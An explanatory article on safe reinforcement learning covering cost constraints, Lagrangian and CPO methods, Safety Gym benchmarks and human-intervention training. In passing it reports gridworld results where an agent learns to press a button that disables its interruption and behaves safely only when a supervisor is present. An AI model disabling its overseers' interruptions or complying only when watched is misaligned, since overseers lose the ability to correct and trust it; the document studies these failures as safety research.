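# Encoding safety in reinforcement learning: cost constraints and human intervention signals

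## Two ways to tell a learning agent what is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have applied it to board games, robotics, traffic signals and self-driving cars. It suits problems such as chess, where it is easier to define success than to explain how to achieve it. Safe reinforcement learning deals with the harm such a program might do while it learns or once it is in use.

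The score may have nothing to do with danger, so somebody has to supply that information separately. Designers can write a cost function, which assigns a number to harm, and set a limit on that number. Or a person can watch the program and step in when something looks dangerous. Either way, the program learns from people's notions of danger. These have gaps and sometimes contradict each other, which raises the question of what the program learns from them.

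### The learning loop

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives a minimal version of the set-up. The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the action a turn of the wheels, and the reward a positive number for each parcel it drops off.

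Many tasks are divided into episodes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small, chessboard-like test environments in which an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent loses one point per step, and the episode ends early if it reaches a goal cell worth 50 points. An agent that reaches the goal in 10 steps therefore scores 40, while one that takes 30 scores 20. After each episode, the environment resets to its starting configuration and the agent tries again.

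Agents usually count later rewards for less, which is discounting. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the return as the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. The same arithmetic applies to bad outcomes: a penalty of 100 for a crash twenty steps off weighs only about 12 in today's decision.

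### Why trial and error is a hazard

An agent with no prior knowledge has to try actions before it can tell good from bad. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and, with a small probability, a random one. García and Fernández point out that most such methods do not account for risk, and that random exploration can damage the agent or injure whatever is near it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never try putting the wet mop into an electrical outlet.

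An agent that learns only from its own experience may need to have an accident in order to learn from it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think this problem can't be completely solved without some prior knowledge of the environment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard agent in a task where grass was off limits spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance. That does no harm in a simulator, but Moldovan and Abbeel observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that the usual guarantees for exploration assume the agent can recover from any mistake, and that most physical systems would break long before they had explored much.

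More training can make an agent better at its task but worse at avoiding harm. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents that were given tasks and stated limits on what they were permitted to use. Before further training, they completed the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. After training on task reward alone, the figure fell to 25.0%, although the agents still received the rules. When the training included a simple yes-or-no penalty for violations, it rose to 91.7%. These conditions were about as favourable as they get, because the tasks always had a compliant solution and a program could easily check for violations.

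### A cost with a limit, or someone who steps in

Like a reward function, a cost function assigns a number to each state and action, but this number measures danger and designers keep it separate from the reward. They then limit the total cost a policy may accumulate, usually on average over episodes. The problem of maximising reward under such limits is formally called a constrained Markov decision process. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, uses several kinds of cost. One humanoid incurs a fixed cost for every time step it spends above a speed limit. Another has to walk under a low ceiling, and its cost grows with how far it rises above the permitted height. The cost limit is 25 per episode, and any policy that stays below it counts as safe.

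If the cost is simply subtracted from the reward, designers have to guess in advance how many deliveries a collision is worth, and nothing caps the total cost. Tomilin and colleagues tested one method that works this way, and it finished below the limit in half of their 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Among the methods with an explicit limit, the most reliable finished below it in 23 combinations, though it earned little reward. The least reliable did so in six, so setting an explicit limit does not guarantee that the agent will keep to it.

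Intervention doesn't require a formula for danger. An overseer, either a person or a program standing in for one, watches the agent and overrides it when something looks dangerous. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that this prevents every violation if the person always acts correctly, but that in complex environments it takes too many hours of human time to be practical.

What the agent experiences depends on the form the intervention takes. Picture a robot rolling towards a staircase:

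- **Block.** The overseer replaces the one dangerous action with a safe one, say a turn to the left, and the episode carries on with the robot in charge. Researchers have tried this with a person guarding agents in Atari video games.
- **Stop.** The overseer ends the episode. The robot goes back to its starting position and loses whatever it might still have earned.
- **Takeover.** A person steers the robot away from the stairs for a while and then hands control back, so the agent's experience now includes a stretch of someone else's driving.

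These differences affect what the agent learns. In one gridworld built by Leike and colleagues, a corridor cell has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends, losing a point per step, which affects its score much as a stop would. A button on a longer route disables the interruption, and the highest-scoring behaviour is to press it first. The agent gets no reward for resisting its overseer, but interruptions lower its score and the button prevents them. Leike and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, which is to override the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. Agents whose algorithms can learn about the best policy from behaviour other than their own are then indifferent to the interruptions.

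The two approaches also differ in timing, since an agent incurs a cost after the harm, while an overseer may intervene beforehand. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares methods that work from a cost limit with one that hands control to a backup policy, which designers trust to keep the agent safe when it loses control. On a four-legged robot, with a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.05 per episode, one of the cost-based methods settled at 0.96, about nineteen times its limit. The backup policy kept falls low. This does not establish that cost limits fail in general, because the cost-based method met its limit on an easier robot and the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the backup method.

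### Safe during training, or safe afterwards

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies with a high return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment matters because a policy that is safe to use can be dangerous to train.

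Tomilin and colleagues measured the costs of four methods both during training and at the end. On the humanoid with the speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, which a table of final scores would not show. The method with the largest overshoot exceeded the limit by an average of more than the limit itself over the training period, and it was also the most efficient learner across the benchmark. The fourth method never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned the task.

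Whether safety violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. *SPoRt* (2025) presents a way to refine an existing policy without making it much less safe. The existing policy came from ordinary training that included several violations, which did not count because only the finished policy was of interest. That seems reasonable in a simulator. But according to Fraunhofer's *Machine Learning*, this kind of learning stays largely inside simulators and controlled settings because random exploration is dangerous. Anyone training a real machine in a real building needs protection from the first step.

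A safety filter can prevent violations during training under the right conditions. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a program screened the agent's actions throughout training, and no violations were recorded in two tasks over five runs with different random seeds. The same learning algorithm without the filter accumulated violations, though at a falling rate. The guarantee holds for a valid filter, so somebody must already know enough about the danger to build one.

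### What "safe" means

Once the period is settled, "safety" still has to be defined. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, opens with five definitions, two of them from general reference works.

Most experiments treat a policy as safe if its average cost stays below a limit. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that this ignores how the cost accumulated. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in each of a hundred episodes has the same average as one that incurs 100 in a single episode and nothing in the rest, even though the first might cause only minor damage each time and the second a serious accident.

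Under another definition, which Gu and colleagues credit to Hans and colleagues, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. This rules out trading harm for reward. It does not account for states that are harmless now but make later harm unavoidable, such as that of a car travelling at full speed ten metres from a wall. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes a "safe set" of states that violate no constraints now from a "feasible set" of states from which the current policy will also avoid violating them later.

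Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at an arbitrary moment can return to its home state with probability at least δ, a level that the user chooses. For a helicopter learning to fly, that means being able to land. They argue against labels because the same action in the same state can belong to a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. If a worn footbridge gives way on one crossing in ten, a robot that crosses once and comes back gets home with probability 0.81, while a robot that makes five round trips gets home with probability 0.35. At δ = 0.8 only the first policy is safe, and a label on the bridge could not distinguish between the two. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that computers can handle.

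The same event can count as a failure under one definition but not another. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift out. A robot that rolls down such a slope has failed by their definition, even though it has broken nothing and may be standing in a spot that nobody would think to label dangerous.

### Incomplete and inconsistent notions of danger

Whichever definition the designers choose, someone has to specify the actual dangers. The specification is incomplete if it omits some hazards, or if it rules out harm without saying what the agent should do. It is inconsistent if it treats similar situations differently, which can happen when one person's judgment changes over time, when different people disagree, or when rules conflict.

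Amodei and colleagues give the standard example of an incomplete written definition of danger. If designers worry about a vase, they can penalise the cleaning robot for knocking it over. The robot will then steer around the vase but may still short out a socket or scrape the walls, because designers may not be able to list every possible disruption. Leike and colleagues call writing out all such constraints "both labor-intensive and brittle".

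Human signals can also be incomplete when they teach an agent what to avoid but not what to achieve. A driving instructor who brakes whenever the learner is about to hit something, and otherwise stays silent, doesn't teach the learner where to go. The learner could avoid every intervention by never leaving the car park.

Written costs can be inconsistent. For example, a delivery robot might operate under two sets of rules. The manufacturer's rules assign a cost to any speed above 4 km/h near people, while the shop's rules assign one only above 6 km/h. Moving at 5 km/h near people then counts as dangerous or safe depending on which rule the program applies.

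Human supervisors often intervene inconsistently. One driving instructor brakes for a cyclist twenty metres ahead while another waits until five, and the same instructor may react more slowly at the end of a long day. Supervisors can miss a danger or raise a false alarm by intervening when there is none. Leike and colleagues built an extreme case in which the agent is punished for stepping on a certain tile only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when, so the punishment gives it a reason to avoid the tile only in those episodes.

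### The two corridors

Methods are easier to compare on an example small enough to work out by hand. In each episode, a robot carries a load across a building once and can take either of two corridors.

| | Reward per trip | Probability of a spill | Cost of a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Corridor B | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The robot gets a reward of 10 for taking corridor A whether or not it spills its load, so the reward carries no information about spills. The robot's only decision is which corridor to take, so a policy can be described by one number, the probability of choosing A.

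## Written cost limits: constrained policy optimization and Safety Gym

The robot in the two corridors gets the most reward by always taking corridor A, but then it spills its load on one trip in five. If the building's managers will accept one spill in twenty trips, they can write this as a cost limit of 0.05 and have a learning algorithm find the best policy within that limit.

### The constrained problem

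A Markov decision process is the formal version of the learning loop. Besides the states, actions and rewards, it specifies the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action and of starting in each state. The constrained version (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions and a limit d for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the expected return of a policy π as J(π) and its expected cost as

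J_C(π) = expected value of C(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γC(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²C(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

where C(s₀, a₀, s₁) is the cost of taking action a₀ in state s₀ and ending up in s₁. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost function, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J(π). Many experiments drop the discount factor γ and simply add up the costs of an episode.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) traces this framework back to work from 1983. If there are few states and the designers know all the probabilities, linear programming finds an optimal policy. The corridor problem is simple enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability that the robot takes corridor A. Its expected reward per trip is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 0.2p. The limit requires 0.2p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.25. Since the reward grows with p, the robot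 should take corridor A a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 7. Always taking B would reduce the average reward to 6, and always taking A would raise the expected cost to four times the limit.

A walking robot with a dozen joints has far too many states for this approach. It needs a neural network for its policy, and the algorithm has to estimate rewards and costs from experience.

### Putting a price on cost

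The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by subtracting a weighted penalty for costs from the agent's reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate, so they don't have to set the fine in advance.

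The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The combined objective is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the λ ≥ 0 that makes it as small as possible. It alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy, treating reward minus λ times cost as if it were the reward.
2. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C(π) − d), or with zero if that is negative.

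The learning rate α controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

For the corridors, L = 6 + 4p − λ(0.2p − 0.05), which rearranges to 6 + 0.05λ + p(4 − 0.2λ). If λ is below 20, 4 − 0.2λ is positive and the best policy is always to take A; if λ is above 20, it is always to take B. At λ = 20, the robot's choice makes no difference to L, which equals 7.0 for every p. The threshold is 20 because corridor A earns 4 more points than B and incurs 0.2 more cost, so avoiding one unit of cost means giving up 20 points.

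This explains why training oscillates. Suppose α = 10 and the robot always switches to the best policy for the current λ. When it takes A, its cost is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises by 1.5 per update. When it takes B, its cost is 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.5. At λ = 19.8 the robot takes A, which raises λ to 21.3. It then takes B for three updates while λ falls to 20.8, 20.3 and back to 19.8, and the cycle repeats. The robot's average cost over the cycle equals the limit, but it never adopts the policy p = 0.25, and its cost is four times the limit in one update out of four.

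The start of training is worse. If λ begins at zero, it takes 14 updates to pass 20, and the robot uses corridor A until then. Lowering α to 1 would lengthen this period to 134 updates and would not stop the switching.

A neural network policy changes gradually, so it wouldn't flip between extremes like this, but the multiplier can still lag behind it. Achiam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", rewarding it for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. It roughly kept to its limit until around iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier caught up. In simpler tasks, they also tried starting λ at 1,000, which prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the Lagrangian method ensures safety once the policy has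 converged but doesn't guarantee it during training.

A fixed penalty works no better. With the ant, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to policies with massive costs, while a penalty of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward. The problem is extreme in the corridors, where a fixed penalty of 19 always sends the robot to A and one of 21 always sends it to B.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

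Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit. CPO predicts the cost of each new policy from data that the agent collected with the old one, because running the new policy to measure its cost would reveal any harm only after it had happened.

The prediction relies on advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy would incur there on average. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same thing for reward. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then

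J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (average of A_C(s, a) over the states and actions of π′) / (1 − γ)

This is exact, but the states that π′ will visit are unknown. CPO uses the states that π visited instead, which is a good approximation only if the two policies behave similarly. It therefore restricts each update to a "trust region", in which the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies (a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ) is at most δ. CPO searches this region for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.

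For a network with thousands of parameters, CPO solves a simplified version of this problem. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the directions in which reward and cost increase fastest, c = J_C(π) − d the current excess over the limit, and H a matrix that measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour. The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

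Giving the cost limit a multiplier λ and the trust region a multiplier η, and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero, yields g − λb − ηHx = 0. The step is therefore

x = (1/η) H⁻¹(g − λb)

Much like the Lagrangian method, CPO updates the policy to increase reward and reduce cost, with cost weighted by λ. But CPO calculates λ from scratch at each update so that the predicted cost meets the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier from its previous update. CPO then shortens the step if the sampled data suggest that it would still break the limit. If no step inside the trust region can satisfy the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

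Suppose the trust region lets the corridor robot change p by at most 0.1 per update. From p = 0.2, maximizing reward alone would raise p to 0.3, but the cost limit stops it at 0.25. From p = 0.5, two cost-reducing updates lower p to 0.4 and then 0.3. The next update lowers it to 0.25, where it stays because the predicted costs in this example are exactly right.

In general they aren't, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

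J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is very loose. With the settings from the paper's experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600ε. The ant's cost limit in the circle task was 10, so unless ε is below about 0.002, the guarantee allows a cost of more than twice the limit. The guarantee also applies to the exact update, not the simplified one the program computes.

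The case for CPO therefore rests on its experiments. These included the circle task and one where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs. CPO kept costs near the limit in every task, and in the two simplest it tracked the limit almost exactly. In most tasks it used a safety margin. A second network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO counted this prediction as an additional cost. CPO came close to the limit even without the margin, but the margin corrected almost all of the remaining error.

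### Averages, probabilities and single states

The constraints so far limit expected cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention other kinds used by researchers. One limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some threshold. Another limits conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%. *TRC* (2023) combines this kind with a trust region. A third limits the expected cost of the next action in each state separately.

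If an episode is a single trip with a cost of 0 or 1, limiting the probability of a spill to 0.05 is the same as limiting the expected cost to 0.05. Limiting the average cost of the worst 10% of trips to 0.05 is much stricter. The robot can then take corridor A on only one trip in forty, for a reward of 6.1.

The other kinds differ from one another once an episode contains several trips. Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day. One policy takes corridor A on a random quarter of trips every day, while another takes it on every trip one day in four and avoids it on the other three days.

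| | A quarter of trips, every day | Every trip, one day in four |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spills per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least one spill in a day | 40% | 22% |
| Probability of three or more spills in a day | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| Highest expected cost of any single trip | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A limit on expected cost can't distinguish between these policies, as Eckel and colleagues objected. A limit on probability can, but which policy it favours depends on the threshold. Spreading the risk out is worse if one spill does as much harm as several, but better if the cleaners can handle two spills and not three. A limit of 0.05 in every state rules out the second policy, because on its bad days every trip carries an expected cost of 0.2. The cost function doesn't determine which of these limits matches the harm, so someone has to decide. Designers who won't accept any violations can also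 end the episode at the first one.

### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for comparing constrained methods. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

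The dangers include circles on the floor that the robot shouldn't enter ("hazards"), fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that it shouldn't press, and moving objects called gremlins. In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, the robot incurred a cost of 1 for every time step with at least one unsafe interaction. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so a robot could do something unsafe in up to 2.5% of steps and still count as safe.

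Ray and colleagues trained CPO alongside two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They averaged the results over three training runs in each of 18 environments and expressed them relative to PPO without a cost limit. "Excess cost" is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds 25.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
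| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The simple Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit, while CPO still had well over half of the excess cost, which contradicts the results from 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out the network that predicted unsafe states.

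The update rules suggest another reason. If CPO's estimates overstate how much a step will reduce cost, the next update can repeat the error because it recalculates λ from similar estimates. In the Lagrangian method, λ adjusts gradually and so reacts slowly, but it keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit. This lets it correct errors even when nobody has identified their cause.

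But keeping excess costs low greatly reduced reward. On Doggo, PPO with a multiplier earned a relative reward of 0.0, even though PPO without a limit could learn the tasks. A robot that does nothing useful can easily stay within its cost limit. Ray and colleagues also caution that they tuned each class of algorithms by hand and that the results don't show the best each could do.

More recent tests show a smaller gap between the methods. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) tested both on nine tasks from a successor to Safety Gym, again with a cost limit of 25. CPO had a cost of 26.9 when Point had to reach goals and 33.3 when Car had to press buttons, compared with 22.0 and 25.8 for PPO with a multiplier. On a simulated humanoid CPO did better, with a cost of 18.3 against 25.5. PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit in four of the nine tasks, mostly by a small amount. The 2019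 ranking therefore seems specific to particular tasks and implementations rather than a general reason to prefer one update rule.

### When the agent underestimates the cost

Both methods depend on estimates of future cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that these estimates tend to be too low, even if the errors cancel out on average. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. An agent trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9 instead of 10. The underestimate spreads when the agent uses it to estimate the costs of earlier states.

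Gao and colleagues checked for this bias in CPO and a refined Lagrangian method by comparing estimated costs with actual costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated the costs. Chance can also mislead an agent. A corridor robot running exactly at its limit will complete 20 trips without a spill about 36% of the time, and its data will then make corridor A look harmless.

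Their remedy, MICE, stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent is in a state that resembles them, MICE adds an extra cost to its estimate. It compares the current state with its 10 nearest neighbours in the memory, and the similarity to each is

K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

An identical state scores 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 scores only about 0.09, so the warning applies mainly to states very close to past trouble. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities, multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the estimates are too high and grows when they are too low.

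Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four running tasks, with 10 million training steps, six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report that it greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks and had none during training in the running tasks, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15, which made the agent more pessimistic everywhere, worked less well. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3.

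These results support the diagnosis, but the memory stores only states to which the written cost function has already assigned a cost. MICE can therefore correct an agent that underestimates a danger only if someone wrote that danger into the cost function. Gao and colleagues also point out that the costs in their simulators were free of noise, which may not be true of a real machine.

### When the multiplier reacts too late

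Belouadah and colleagues tackle the slow multiplier. Their method, CSPO, keeps the Lagrangian updates but adds a temporary surcharge to λ whenever the policy exceeds its limit:

effective λ = λ + α × (excess cost) / (steepness of the cost)²

The steepness is how quickly the expected cost changes as the policy's parameters change, and α is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the correction. Getting back under the limit takes a larger correction where the cost changes slowly, but the same correction might overshoot where it changes quickly. The penalty is zero once the policy is within its limit, so it doesn't change the solution of the original problem.

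For the corridor robot, the cost 0.2p has a steepness of 0.2, so the surcharge is 25α times the excess. With α = 0.85, the value used for the running tasks, the sudden switch at λ = 20 partly disappears. At λ = 19.8, the best policy is to take A on every trip under the plain method, but on only about 30% of trips with the surcharge, because the surcharge shrinks as p approaches 0.25. If λ starts at zero and rises as before, the robot still takes A on every trip for the first 12 updates, and then p falls smoothly towards 0.25 while λ approaches 20 from below. The correction removes the oscillation in this example but hardly shortens the initial dangerous period.

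In the experiments, CSPO finished below the cost limit of 25 in all nine tasks, with costs between 4.8 and 24.5. It often earned more reward than PPO with a multiplier, with 23.8 against 21.8 when Point had to reach goals and 1,692 against 607 on a one-legged hopping robot. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, another method earned 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO earned 2,008.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many rounds of training the agent needed to get back within the limit after a violation. The humanoid needed 2.3 rounds where the cost was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, because CSPO deliberately takes smaller corrective steps when the cost is steep. Their violation rate excludes the first 30% of training, when a multiplier that begins near zero has the least effect. They acknowledge that the method needs accurate estimates of steepness, which are hard to get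 when costs are rare.

### Defects in the written costs

Better algorithms bring the agent closer to solving the problem as written, but the solution will be flawed if the cost function or its limit is flawed.

The simplest defect is a missing hazard. Suppose corridor B has a glass display that the robot breaks on one trip in ten, and nobody has written a cost for it. The optimum is still p = 0.25 and the multiplier is still 20. The limit on spills raises the breakage rate from zero to 7.5% of all trips, because the robot would otherwise always take corridor A but now takes B on three trips out of four. Safety Gym deliberately includes such a case. The easier version of its goal task has one vase in the scene, but hitting it incurs no cost, so a robot can satisfy the limit and still knock the vase over.

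An average limit also permits harm that the designers know about. At 0.05 spills per trip, a robot that makes 1,000 trips is allowed to spill 50 loads, and the optimal policy uses the whole allowance because taking more risk earns more reward. Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems reasonable for spilled coffee but is much harder to accept for injuries, where preventing even the last one matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against mistaking the Lagrangian method for a hard safety filter and adds that physical systems often need further safeguards.

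Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of danger, but Ray and colleagues combined them all in a single limit. This is also a problem, because it makes 25 steps inside a painted circle as acceptable as 25 steps in contact with a moving object.

Using several limits avoids this but makes conflicts possible. The delivery robot can satisfy both of its speed rules by keeping to the stricter one, but other combinations of limits leave no feasible policy. Suppose corridor B is slow and makes the robot late on 40% of its trips there, while A never does. If the robot may be late on at most 20% of all trips, it has to take A at least half the time, but it can take A at most a quarter of the time without exceeding the limit on spills.

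The Lagrangian method can't settle in this situation. Whatever the robot does, twice its excess in spills plus its excess in lateness is exactly 0.1. Twice the multiplier for spills plus the multiplier for lateness therefore rises by at least 0.1 times the learning rate at every update and never stops rising. The robot's behaviour depends on the relative size of the two multipliers at the time. CPO's cost-reducing step would not help either, since Achiam and colleagues designed it for a single limit that the agent has temporarily exceeded. The analysis of CSPO assumes that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, which rules out conflicts. Even a single limit of zero breaks that assumption, because costs in this setting are never negative. None of these experiments tested conflicting limits, so they provide no evidence about how the methods would behave under them.

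An agent with a written cost function still has to learn from accidents. The designers may assign a cost of 1 to each spill, but the robot has to spill something to discover that spills happen in corridor A. For this reason, Ray and colleagues consider methods with a memory or a learned model of the environment especially promising. If an accident is rare and severe, the agent may see none during training and behave as if the risk were zero.

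### The case for writing costs down

Ray and colleagues argue that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s is useful even if neither list is perfect. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. They are responding to the objection that constraints only move the specification problem, since designers can misspecify a cost function just as they can a reward function. They add that costs need not be handwritten, because algorithms can also learn cost functions from human judgements.

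The corridor example supports part of this argument. If the reward for corridor A rises from 10 to 14, a fixed penalty of 20 per spill no longer works, because the break-even penalty is now 40. The limit of 0.05 still allows one spill in twenty trips, and the optimal policy still takes A a quarter of the time. The right penalty depends on everything else in the task, whereas a limit sets an outcome that people can understand and check.

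It is less certain that agents themselves carry safe behaviour from one task to another. Ray and colleagues describe their claims about easier transfer as conjectures, and they propose experiments that change the task but keep the safety requirements the same, or the reverse. An agent might lose its safe behaviour while learning a new task, even if its cost function is unchanged. A cost function that is complete for one building might also be incomplete for another that contains a glass display.

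Writing costs down does make such gaps easier to find. Before training starts, an inspector can read the list of costs, ask the staff what is missing, and check whether the limits are compatible. That compatibility check takes a few lines of arithmetic for the corridors, but for a walking robot it may be as hard as training the policy. Inspection can catch the unpenalised vase, for example, because it appears in the published description of the environment.

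## A person who blocks dangerous actions: the Atari experiments

An agent with a written cost function has to spill a load before it can learn that corridor A is risky. A person in the corridor could steady the load when it began to slide, so that the robot learns from the intervention instead of the accident. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this approach on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training.

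Saunders and colleagues worked with model-free agents, which learn directly from rewards and don't build a model of how their environment behaves. They saw no way to prevent every catastrophe with these agents except to have a person ready to intervene. But an agent may need 100 million time steps of training, far more than anyone can watch, so they also wanted a program that could take over from the person.

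### From the overseer to a classifier

The overseer checks every action that the agent proposes before it reaches the game. When the overseer replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the agent also receives a penalty in place of its normal reward. The computer stores each state and proposed action with a label that records whether the overseer blocked it. Training then goes as follows:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down version of the game and blocks catastrophic actions. Two of the paper's authors did this job.
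2. The game pauses while a classifier learns to imitate the person's decisions. The classifier is a neural network that takes the game image and the proposed action and estimates whether the person would block it.
3. The person leaves and the classifier does the blocking while the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The classifier then stays in place permanently, because the agent may still explore at random or forget what it has learned. Saunders and colleagues call the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL).

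The classifier gives each proposed action a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted no misses and accepted false alarms in return. They advise starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

In principle, the classifier should also learn which safe action to substitute, but the experiments used simpler rules. In Road Runner, for example, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again until the classifier accepted its action. The classifier always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent never ran out of options. This meant that one action would be allowed even if all of them were dangerous.

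Blocks can prevent the harm on their own, but without a penalty the agent has little reason to stop proposing dangerous actions. In the corridor example, suppose the overseer catches every sliding load and replaces the reward for that trip with a penalty of size P. A trip through corridor A then brings 10 with probability 0.8 and −P with probability 0.2, for an average of 8 − 0.2P. Corridor B still brings 6, so the robot prefers B once P is above 10. If P is only 5, the robot keeps using A and the overseer has to catch a load on one trip in five, but nothing spills. As long as the overseer never misses, a penalty that is too low only makes more work for the overseer, whereas it would cause accidents if designers relied on the penalty alone.

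### Danger without a definition

Saunders and colleagues deliberately let the overseer decide what counts as catastrophic, which is any action the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even from a beginner. A car that is still learning to drive, for instance, may go too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. They argue that writing out every danger by hand does not scale to complex settings. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. He suggested applying the method to a chatbot, with a person reviewing its replies and blocking the offensive ones.

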